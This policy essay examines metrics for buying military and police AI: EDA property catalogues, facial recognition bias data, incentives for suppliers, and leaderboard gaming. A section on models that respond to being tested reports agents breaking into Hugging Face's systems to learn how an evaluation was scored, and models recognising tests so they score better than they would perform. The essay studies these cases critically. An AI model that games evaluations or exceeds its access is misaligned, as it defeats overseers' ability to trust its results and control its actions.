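An indicator from a large, recent test can still leave out something the official needs to know. The European Defence Agency has catalogued 47 properties that bear on whether military AI is trustworthy, with definitions and suggested metrics. For 15 of them, the entry under metrics is "None". Those 15 include all five properties that the agency classes as safety properties, among them autonomy, certification and sovereignty (how far a technology leaves European states in control).

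| Property | What the agency suggests measuring | Could a buyer put it in a contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery) | Yes |
| Data timeliness | Time now minus the time of the latest record | Yes |
| Reliability | Results on familiar, slightly unusual and hostile inputs, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and calibration | Yes, as several figures |
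| Bias | "Use a statistical approach" | Only after choosing the groups and the statistic |
| Accountability | A reference to published research | No |
| Predictability, usability, sovereignty | None | No |

Even the workable formulas can leave out useful information. A system that runs for an average of 190 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair has 95% availability, as does one that runs for 19 hours and takes one hour to repair. A crew on a short patrol could probably cope much better with a one-hour breakdown than a ten-hour one. The agency recommends accuracy as the measure of model correctness, but the detector that never reports a ship scored 99% on it.

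An indicator marked "None" may still be measurable. One of the 15 is function gain, which is whether AI lets people do something they could not do before. A buyer can often test this by comparing results with and without the system. Function gain matters because a system can make very few errors and still be of little use. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces with live facial recognition. The system made only one false match but did not lead directly to any arrests.

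### Error rates that differ between groups

Differences between groups are easy to measure, but an average conceals them. The clearest UK evidence comes from the Police National Database, in which police can search about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces. The police can set a threshold, the lowest similarity score that counts as a possible match.

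For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own photograph was in the database, and in 3,914 it was not. The table shows how often the software found the right person when their photograph was there, and how often it returned someone else when it was not.

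| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

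At a threshold of 0.80, about one search in ten for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else, compared with about one in 1,000 for a White woman. An official who saw only the overall figures of 99.0% and 2.7% would not see this difference and might well be satisfied. The difference is far too large to be luck, but its exact size is uncertain. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, and the rate for White women is based on only one or two false matches.

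The threshold affects whom the errors affect as well as how many there are. Raising it to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. Police also use these searches to identify missing or dead people, so a Black family could be less likely to get an answer.

The average also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, the false match rate was 34% when the laboratory gave equal weight to six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. When it reweighted the same results to resemble police arrests, in which White men are the largest group, the rate fell to 13%. A supplier could truthfully quote either figure, and neither would show how the software performs for Black women.

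Later tests found smaller differences at suitable settings. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the software chosen to replace the police's existing system made no errors on the same images within one range of thresholds. Differences returned outside that range. At a threshold so high that the software found only 95% of people overall, it found 95% of Black men but 90% of Black women.

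A perfect result on 401 people is encouraging but not conclusive. If each of the 60 Black women counts as one trial, the failure rate for Black women could be as high as almost 5%, at 95% confidence. The testers also identified the best range of thresholds from the same images that produced the perfect score, so new images would give a fairer test of that range.

Tests of live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, also show how much the threshold matters. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* summarises a test published in 2023. The system made no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 or higher, but at 0.58 and 0.56 it wrongly matched significantly more Black people than White or Asian people. At thresholds between 0.58 and 0.64, it made eight false matches with no significant difference between groups, but so few errors could reveal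 only a very large difference. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that a more recent system showed no significant differences at two of the three thresholds tested.

These results may not apply to blurred security footage. In the test of the police database, photographers retook most pictures that were out of focus, and the test database was about a hundredth the size of the real one. A larger database gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. A buyer therefore needs the error rates for each group at the threshold, image quality and database size that the police will use.

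### People who rely on the results

The Home Office's main answer to the bias was that people check every match. According to its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings, a trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then looks for other evidence. The laboratory had not tested either check. So although the software's error rates were known in detail, nobody had measured how often the whole process accuses the wrong person.

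Police inspectors later found that the checks did not always work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of their report. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some acted without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several people.

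An inspection can show that such mistakes happen, but it takes a controlled experiment to show how much the software changes people's decisions. Experimenters would compare people alone, the software alone and the two together, on cases that include some wrong advice. They could then calculate

accuracy together = a × c + (1 − a) × d,

where a is the software's accuracy, c is the share of correct advice that people accept, and d is the share of wrong advice that they correct.

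In an invented example, analysts use software to help them decide whether a vehicle is military or civilian. Alone, the analysts are right 85% of the time and the software 90%. The analysts accept 90% of the software's correct advice and correct 30% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy with the software is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%, which is worse than either alone. A buyer could not have predicted this from the two separate scores.

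People improve on the software only if the wrong advice they correct outweighs the right advice they reject:

d / (1 − c) > a / (1 − a).

When software is 90% accurate, human review improves accuracy only if analysts are more than nine times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. In the example they are only three times as likely. With 99% accurate software, they would have to be more than 99 times as likely. Human review may therefore add least to accuracy when the software is very good, which is also when an official might feel safest relying on it. Review can still be worthwhile if the rare mistakes it catches are the most dangerous ones.

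### The law of armed conflict and harm to civilians

A model test can measure some of the errors that endanger civilians. Suppose a detector mistakes 10 of 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones, an error rate of 1%. If 20 of the vehicles are ambulances and 5 of the 10 mistakes involve ambulances, the error rate for ambulances is 25%. Testers can solve this part of the problem, which also occurs in facial recognition, by reporting a separate error rate for each type of vehicle.

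A detector's recall does not measure whether an attack would be lawful. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered. It also forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Attacking a tank in an empty field may be lawful. An hour later, with the detector's recall unchanged, an attack may be unlawful because the crew has surrendered or the tank is beside a crowded shelter.

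No single number can show whether an attack is proportionate, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The commander also has to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive from the information available at the time. Two attacks that each put five civilians at risk can differ in legality if one would stop an imminent assault and the other would destroy an empty lorry.

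Numbers can still inform that judgment. For example, the Israeli algorithm that estimated civilian numbers from mobile phone data could have had an average error close to zero if it overestimated how many people were in some streets and underestimated how many were in shelters where phones were off. A commander would need to know about the underestimates, because they could make an unlawful attack seem lawful. Testers could report how often, and by how much, the true number of civilians exceeded the estimate in the kinds of places where the armed force intends to use the tool.

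The time people have to decide also matters. The European Defence Agency lists five levels of autonomy for weapons, from one where a person selects every target to one where the program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. At the third level, the program selects targets and a person must approve each attack. An officer using a weapon that proposes 120 targets an hour has 30 seconds to consider each, while an officer using one that proposes six an hour has ten minutes. Both weapons have the same level of autonomy, and the agency offers no metric that would distinguish them.

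The catalogue has no separate entry for compliance with the law or harm to civilians, so a buyer who used it as a checklist could miss both. Before they field a new weapon, the UK and other parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This review can set conditions for use, but it can't replace the commander's assessment of a particular attack.

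### Models that respond to being tested

The tests described so far rely on a system behaving the same way in a test as in service. Unlike a ship detector, a general-purpose model may find clues in its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it would in service, or pursue a high score instead of the task that the score is meant to represent.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the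 evaluation was scored.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but they spent six days on its premises and used computing credits it supplied. They inferred the agents' motive from what the agents wrote and did. Their findings are still direct evidence that a capable model can treat the scoring as something to investigate and influence. A buyer who saw only a high score could not tell whether it came from doing the task well.

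In a correction to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to consider the failures that remained, the limits of its monitoring and the evidence that the model was aware of being evaluated. The card also covers cases in which the model reasoned about how it would be graded.

The effect on a failure-free test can be large. Suppose a model fails on 5% of jobs in service, but recognises 90% of tests and never fails when it does. Its failure rate in testing is then

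5% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5%.

A buyer who requires 99% reliability and accepts only models that complete 299 trials without a failure should almost never accept one that fails 5% of the time. But a model that fails 5% of the time in use and only 0.5% of the time in the trials has a 22% chance of passing. More trials of the same kind would make the 0.5% estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to 5%.

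In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research write that they know of no evaluation that can positively guarantee that a model will behave as intended. They compare evaluations to a background check because evaluations can detect bad behaviour. Apollo studies models that conceal their aims, and its work includes such evaluations, so it has an interest in governments using more of them. The logic is still sound, because evaluations can justify rejecting a model after one serious failure but cannot prove that a model is safe, even if it passes them all.

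OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after bad results on alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. Buyers should therefore use alignment tests to reject models, and rely on restricted access and monitoring to protect against what the tests miss.

### Dependence on other companies and countries

A test score describes a product at one moment, but the buyer also depends on the companies that supply it. The police database was still using version 5.5 of its supplier's software when the laboratory tested it, although version 5.9 was available. The supplier, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Even if the supplier's claim is correct, the upgrades did not help the people police searched for with the old version.

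Hidden dependence can also make a backup less useful than it seems. Suppose a navy buys boat detectors from two suppliers, and each detector misses 10% of boats. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of boats. If both suppliers built on the same open model, and one detector misses half of the boats that the other misses, both will miss 5%. The navy can measure this by running both detectors on the same images, but it might not think to do so unless the suppliers disclose what their products have in common.

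Access to a model can end for reasons unrelated to its performance. The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model in September 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A supplier whose product relied on a banned model would need a replacement, even if the product had scored well. If a government uses a model hosted abroad, another country's laws may also restrict the service or let that country's authorities demand data.

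Secrecy makes these dependencies harder to avoid. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026), Karner, Knack and colleagues interviewed people in all three fields. They heard that police organisations often cannot describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so these organisations return to the few companies that already have clearance, and worry about becoming locked in. Independent testing can also depend on outside suppliers, as when the National Physical Laboratory subcontracted part of its work on live facial recognition to a private company.

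A buyer cannot reliably estimate how likely a foreign government is to cut off a service, because such decisions are rare and political. But it can measure how well prepared it is, either by counting the suppliers able to take over or by holding a drill in which staff switch to another model and record how many days it takes to restore the original performance. If a unit can operate without the system for 7 days and the switch takes 60, the buyer has found a serious weakness.

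### Whether officials use judgment beside the numbers

Defenders of indicators can argue that not every property needs a score. Lawyers can assess the law, security staff can examine the supply chain, and the official can weigh their advice alongside the test results. JSP 936 is supposed to work this way, and there is no better method for questions such as proportionality. But this fails if officials defer to whichever figure is easiest to count.

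Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 of bias in their database. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

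Police leaders considered the omitted property and acted on it for a month. They then changed their minds because of a figure that poorly measured what they had lost. It counted searches that returned anybody, whether or not that person was the right one. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 in 100 correct matches. If the police made a similar change, the much larger fall in their figure could mean that genuine matches score lower on poor photographs, or that many of the earlier leads were wrong. The police could have checked a sample of the lost leads from each group to find out.

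Outsiders had little chance to question the decision. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and the final report arrived in April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a collection of parliamentary records. The Home Office published the findings in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the problem only the week before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. At about 25,000 searches a month, police would have run some 350,000 between the reversal and publication.

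In the police's favour, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match. The police also reissued their guidance, and the Home Office bought new software and asked for the inspection that exposed the weak checks. In November 2026 the Home Office announced an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*. Judgment eventually led to changes, but most came after publication.

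This is one case from policing, and defence officials may behave differently. The Ministry of Defence does not publish enough about its approvals for outsiders to check. Still, the police had reliable error rates for each group and a trade-off they understood, which is more than most officials will have for legal risk or dependence on a foreign supplier. They appear to have lacked a limit agreed beforehand. If they had decided, for example, that no group's false match rate could exceed 1%, forces that wanted a lower threshold would have had to argue openly for an exception.

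## How indicators change what suppliers do

An easily measured indicator can distort suppliers' decisions as well as officials'. When a contract depends on a test score, the supplier has a reason to raise the score, even in ways that don't improve the product.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), an economics paper on how to pay people who have several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task and pays for results on it, workers move their time to that task until another hour would earn them the same on any task. If they always earn less from the other tasks, they spend no time on them. For example, if a school pays teachers by test results, they may spend less time teaching anything the tests leave out.

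### A supplier with 100 engineer-days

In an invented example, the supplier of the smuggler-spotting drone has 100 engineer-days left before delivery. Its engineers can improve the detector on clear images, which the navy tests, or harden it against haze, which the navy does not test. Both kinds of work bring diminishing returns. If the engineers spend x days on clear images and y days on haze, then, in percentage points,

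recall in clear weather = 80 + 1.5√x

recall in haze = 50 + 3√y.

Half the boats in service appear in haze, so recall in service is the average of recall in haze and recall without haze. The supplier has already paid its engineers and chooses the split that earns the largest fee.

| Fee | Days on clear images | Days on haze | Test score (clear weather) | Recall in haze | Recall in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
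| £10,000 per point of test score | 100 | 0 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| £5,000 per point of test score and £5,000 per point of recall in service | 69 | 31 | 92.5% | 66.7% | 79.6% |
| £10,000 per point of recall in service | 20 | 80 | 86.7% | 76.8% | 81.8% |

Under the first fee, moving one day to haze would cost the supplier about £750 and raise recall in service by about 1.5 points. The navy does not pay for those points, so the supplier has no financial reason to make the change. The drone that finds the most boats in service has the lowest test score, and an official who chose among the three drones by test score would buy the one that performs worst in service.

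A supplier paid for service results will want a higher price, because its fee will depend partly on chance. If the navy measures recall in service with 100 of its own boats, chance typically moves the result by about four points, which changes the second fee by about £20,000. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the reward for the easily measured one. The navy could pay a fixed fee and require only a minimum test score. But this would help only if the supplier cared about haze for some other reason, such as its reputation or its chance of winning the next contract.

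### Evidence from a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of developers adapting to an AI test concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

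"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. The paper found no private testing by academic laboratories.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the uncertainty of the scores, so a developer who is free to discard the lower score can gain this much by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are a poor guide to the size of the gain because they give inconsistent results, about 100 points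 from testing 10 versions but about 50 points from testing 20.

Training a model for the test takes more engineering than picking the luckiest version, and is closer to what Holmström and Milgrom described. When the researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, so they had more opportunity than most to do this, but the study does not show that they did.

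More than half of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site. The site's organisers replied that they invited every developer to submit models, and that it was not unfair for some to submit more than others. But the result for the identical copies is hard to dismiss, because it does not depend on what counts as fair. Other benchmarks have the same problem. Luck raised the top score on all 14 that Xu and colleagues examined in 2026.

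Meta's entry also shows that the model a buyer tests may differ from the one it receives. The Llama 4 model that ranked second on the site in April 2025 was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. A defence buyer should therefore record exactly which version it tested and repeat at least part of the test on the copy the supplier delivers.

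All this evidence comes from commercial chat models. Nobody appears to have studied whether defence suppliers behave the same way, but suppliers could in the UK's AI Model Arena if its rules let each one enter many versions and keep the best result.

### Tests that improved products

Suppliers' efforts to do well on a test are useful when the test measures something that matters. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit a barrier. Many cars did badly, and manufacturers strengthened them. The institute later found that drivers of cars with good ratings were less likely to die in frontal crashes.

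For the first few years, however, the institute tested only the driver's side. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings, and only one protected the passenger well enough to earn a good rating. Some manufacturers had improved the side the institute tested much more than the other. The institute then began rating the passenger's side as well, and manufacturers improved that too. The test saved lives, but the institute had to keep looking for what the test missed.

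Facial recognition also improved while NIST, the US measurement agency, was publishing comparisons of suppliers' software. The best programs failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. NIST attributed most of the gain to a new kind of neural network, which developers would probably have adopted even without the comparisons. Buyers could at least use them to see which suppliers had adopted it successfully.

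### What contracts measure and what failure costs

A contract can tie a reward or penalty directly to an indicator, whereas a supplier's place on a leaderboard affects its income indirectly, through its reputation.

| Instrument | What the buyer measures | Who measures it | What failure can cost the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success metrics in US prototype agreements | Whatever the two sides negotiate | A DoD official decides whether the supplier has met them | A production award |
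| US rules on buying AI for civil agencies | Performance standards that each agency sets | The agency, preferably with data that the supplier cannot see | Payment or the contract, depending on its terms |
| Key performance indicators under the UK Procurement Act 2023 | Normally at least three measures that the buyer chooses, in contracts above £5 million | The buyer, at least once a year | A published poor rating and, in serious cases, exclusion from later contracts |

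DoD often buys new AI through prototype agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules. A success metric is a condition in such an agreement. According to Pistillo and Stix, the prototype is complete when an approving official decides that the supplier has satisfied the metrics, which can combine measurements with subjective judgments. Completion can lead to a production award, which US law allows DoD to make without another competition if it held one for the prototype. Meeting the success metrics can therefore be worth far more to a supplier than the prototype itself.

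Unlike a fee for each point, a pass mark doesn't reward a supplier for improving beyond it. Suppose the drone's only success metric is 90% recall in clear weather. The supplier reaches it after 44 of its 100 days and has no financial reason to spend the other 56 on the drone. If DoD adds a second metric of 70% recall in haze, the supplier needs another 44 days, so it can still meet both metrics in time. Recall in service is then 80%, close to the best possible. To choose such pass marks, DoD needs to know roughly what is achievable, because a mark that is too high will drive away good suppliers and one that is too low will change nothing.

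Pistillo and Stix propose adding alignment tests to the success metrics. Some would look for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its users did not intend. Others would check whether safeguards could contain such a model. DoD would set acceptable failure rates before testing, for example no more than a stated number of secret leaks in several thousand tests. For warfighting, the acceptable rate might be zero. A company whose model exceeded these rates would not receive a production award. The agreement would also specify how much access, time and money the testers get. Pistillo and Stix accept that nobody can yet justify a precise threshold for scheming, so they would use the rates to identify clearly intolerable results.

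The proposal would give suppliers a financial reason to work on alignment, which they might otherwise postpone when a deadline is close. But a supplier that knows the tests can train its model to pass them, and some models recognise tests even without that training. The proposal would work better if DoD kept the tests secret and changed them often.

Suppliers also do some of the measuring. DoD's 2025 agreements with four leading AI companies scheduled them to forecast the risks of their own future models, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of how AI companies use the language of safety, doubted DoD's claim that the companies were skilled at this. They probably know the most about their unreleased models, but if they forecast a serious risk, they may have to delay a product to fix it, so DoD also needs forecasts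 from other people. DefenseScoop reported that DoD's AI office had not made clear whether or how it vetted the four companies' models before the awards.

The US Office of Management and Budget's rules of April 2025 largely let each civil agency choose its own measures and penalties. They do not cover national security systems. The rules bar suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's consent, which helps agencies that want to reuse their test questions.

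Under an executive order from July 2025, federal contracts for language models must require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the supplier pays to remove the system. The order does not define a metric for either quality. A cautious supplier might therefore spend a lot of time on how its model answers political questions, even if the agency mainly needs it to read benefit claims accurately.

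Since February 2025, the UK's Procurement Act 2023 has required public bodies to set and publish key performance indicators, unless they consider that indicators would not be an appropriate way to assess the supplier. The Act does not specify which indicators to use, so the buyer of a chatbot could choose hours of availability, speed of response and punctual invoices, then publish three good ratings for a chatbot that often gives wrong answers. The public would learn more from one indicator based on the accuracy of a random sample of answers than from those three.

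A poor rating under the Act carries no fine unless the contract includes one, but other public bodies can exclude a supplier that performed badly and failed to improve after a proper chance to do so. The threat of exclusion is probably weaker in defence, because the Ministry of Defence can withhold information on national security grounds. Small contracts are also exempt from the requirement. The ministry's 2026 competition for drone models, with a listed value of £2.5 million, would fall below the threshold.

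### Who does the testing

A good indicator can still mislead if the person measuring it wants a particular answer. Karner and colleagues held 15 interviews with people in government and industry for their January 2026 study of the UK assurance market. Several interviewees in government and the wider public sector thought that suppliers who vouched for the safety of their own products had a conflict of interest. Fifteen interviews can show which problems people in the field recognise, but not how common each one is.

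Outside testers often cannot get the evidence they need. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that assurance firms had limited access to training data and details of how the armed forces would use a system. Military secrecy makes access harder, and suppliers also have commercial reasons to keep such material private. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes growing tension in late 2025 between DoD and AI developers over intellectual property.

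Testing also costs small suppliers more relative to their income. A £100,000 independent assessment would take 10% of a £1 million contract but only 0.1% of a £100 million one. Small assurance firms have similar difficulties, as they may be unable to take on a risky project, to give up the rights to a tool they develop, or to survive if funding stops after a pilot. If only large firms can afford to be tested or to test others, the buyer has fewer products to choose from and fewer independent opinions about them.

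Some testers have other business with the companies they test, and some firms that sell assurance are AI developers themselves. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on private evaluation, uses Scale AI as an example of a company that ranks models without fully disclosing its method. DoD hired Scale AI in 2024 to develop a way of testing language models. The company also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. An official who relies on its results should ask what it earns from the developers it ranks, though these ties don't show that any of the results are wrong.

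The UK government is developing a professional certification scheme and a skills framework for people who assess AI, to make good testers easier to identify. It has also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026. Karner and colleagues support certification because buyers struggle to judge which assurance firms are good, but they caution that certification bodies need to understand defence.

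A tester certified as competent may still want to please the company that pays for the test. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

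A defence ministry could copy the arrangement by keeping a list of cleared testers, assigning them to suppliers at random, paying them itself and repeating a sample of their tests, although software is harder to measure than smoke. Paying centrally would also remove much of the burden on small suppliers. One government interviewee in the UK study wanted a similar division of work, in which the government sets the criteria and thresholds, outside firms assess systems against them, and the government validates the results.

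### When contract terms outweigh test scores

Suppliers also learn from the deals that governments reject. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told DoD to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's account. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in February it refused to remove those limits. In March DoD designated it a supply chain risk, a step that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls unprecedented.

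Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. DoD could still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI noted in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked that court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, based on its past decisions.

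Neither ruling, as reported, depended on Claude's test results. A supplier could conclude that accepting the buyer's terms matters more than a high score, at least when they disagree about something this important.

The dispute was partly about reliability. Reuters reports that Anthropic considers AI not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. The UK's JSP 936 requires a team to state the conditions in which its system works acceptably, for which it needs honest information from the supplier. Suppliers may admit fewer limits if they believe that admitting one will lose them the contract. Anthropic has argued that the September ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

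DoD can fairly reply that a supplier can warn a buyer about a weakness without controlling what the buyer does. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the Washington majority's finding that DoD "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work that DoD considered authorised. A model that stops working mid-operation is unreliable for the commander, whatever the supplier's reason, and an accuracy test would not reveal that risk. The buyer can reduce the risk by holding its own copy of the model, or by agreeing in advance how the supplier may change the model and how much notice it must give.

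Other suppliers cannot draw a simple lesson from the case, because OpenAI's deal with DoD appears to contain two of the limits that DoD had just refused to accept from Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* found no good explanation for why DoD treated the two companies differently. Suppliers may plausibly now disclose less about their products' weaknesses, but nobody has measured whether they do.

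A document from OpenAI's prototype agreement shows how a buyer's preference about terms could become an indicator. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that DoD wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

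Whatever the signed version contains, the refusal rate would be a poor metric on its own. Suppose users make 1,000 requests, including 20 unlawful ones that the model should refuse. A model that refuses 18 of those and 12 lawful requests has a refusal rate of 3%. A model that refuses nothing would look better, with a rate of 0%. DoD could instead measure the share of lawful requests that the model refuses (12 of 980, or 1.2%) and the share of unlawful ones that it carries out (2 of 20, or 10%). A supplier paid on both figures would have a reason to make the model refuse fewer lawful requests while still refusing unlawful ones.

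### Hidden tests and payment for service results

Hiding the test data is the most common defence against suppliers who train for a test, but it becomes less effective over time because a supplier learns something from every score it receives. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every result, including those for private versions, and suggest a limit of three private versions at a time. In a hypothetical case, a supplier enters several versions of a detector, all truly 90% accurate, and tests each on a separate set of 500 images. The best of 27 versions will score about 92.7% on average, and the best of three about 91.1%. Publishing every score would show the buyer how many versions the supplier had tried.

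The buyer can also replace some of the test items each time. If it replaces all of them, it can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier test. It could replace a quarter and run an unchanged open model on the old and new items. Suppose a supplier's detector scores 95% on the old images and 88% on the new ones. If the open model also drops by seven points, the new images are probably harder. If it scores the same on both, the supplier has probably fitted its detector to the old images.

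Keeping the test conditions secret may help more than keeping the images secret. Suppose the navy pays £10,000 per point of test score but tosses a coin after delivery to decide whether to test the drone in clear weather or in haze. The supplier's expected fee is £10,000 times the average of the two recall rates. If the supplier cares only about the expected fee, it will spend 20 days on clear images and 80 on haze, as it would if the navy paid for results in service. The navy gets the same drone without waiting for service data. But it can include only the conditions it has thought of, and the supplier will charge something for the risk.

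Paying for results in service can also reward suppliers for working on conditions that nobody anticipated. The best evidence comes from machinery. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) compared two kinds of maintenance contract for Rolls-Royce aircraft engines. Under one, the customer paid for each repair. Under the other, the customer paid for the hours the engine ran, so the manufacturer lost money when an engine broke down. Engines were 25% to 40% more reliable when customers paid by the hour.

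A crew knows at once when an engine stops, but the navy does not know about the boats its drone misses, so it would have to base payment on test boats. If it sends out 100 a month, as in the earlier monitoring plan, a year's results will typically vary by only about one percentage point through chance, compared with four for a single batch of 100. The contract also has to separate the supplier's failures from the navy's. If payment depends on how many smugglers the navy catches, the supplier loses money when a patrol vessel breaks down. If payment depends only on whether the drone sends an alert, the supplier can earn more by making the detector so sensitive that the operator is overwhelmed. The contract therefore also needs a limit on false alerts.

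Late payment is hardest on small firms. If the navy holds back 20% of a £1 million fee until the end of the first year, a start-up may have to borrow £200,000 to pay its staff. Monthly payments based on the latest test boats would ease this problem, but each payment would depend more on chance.
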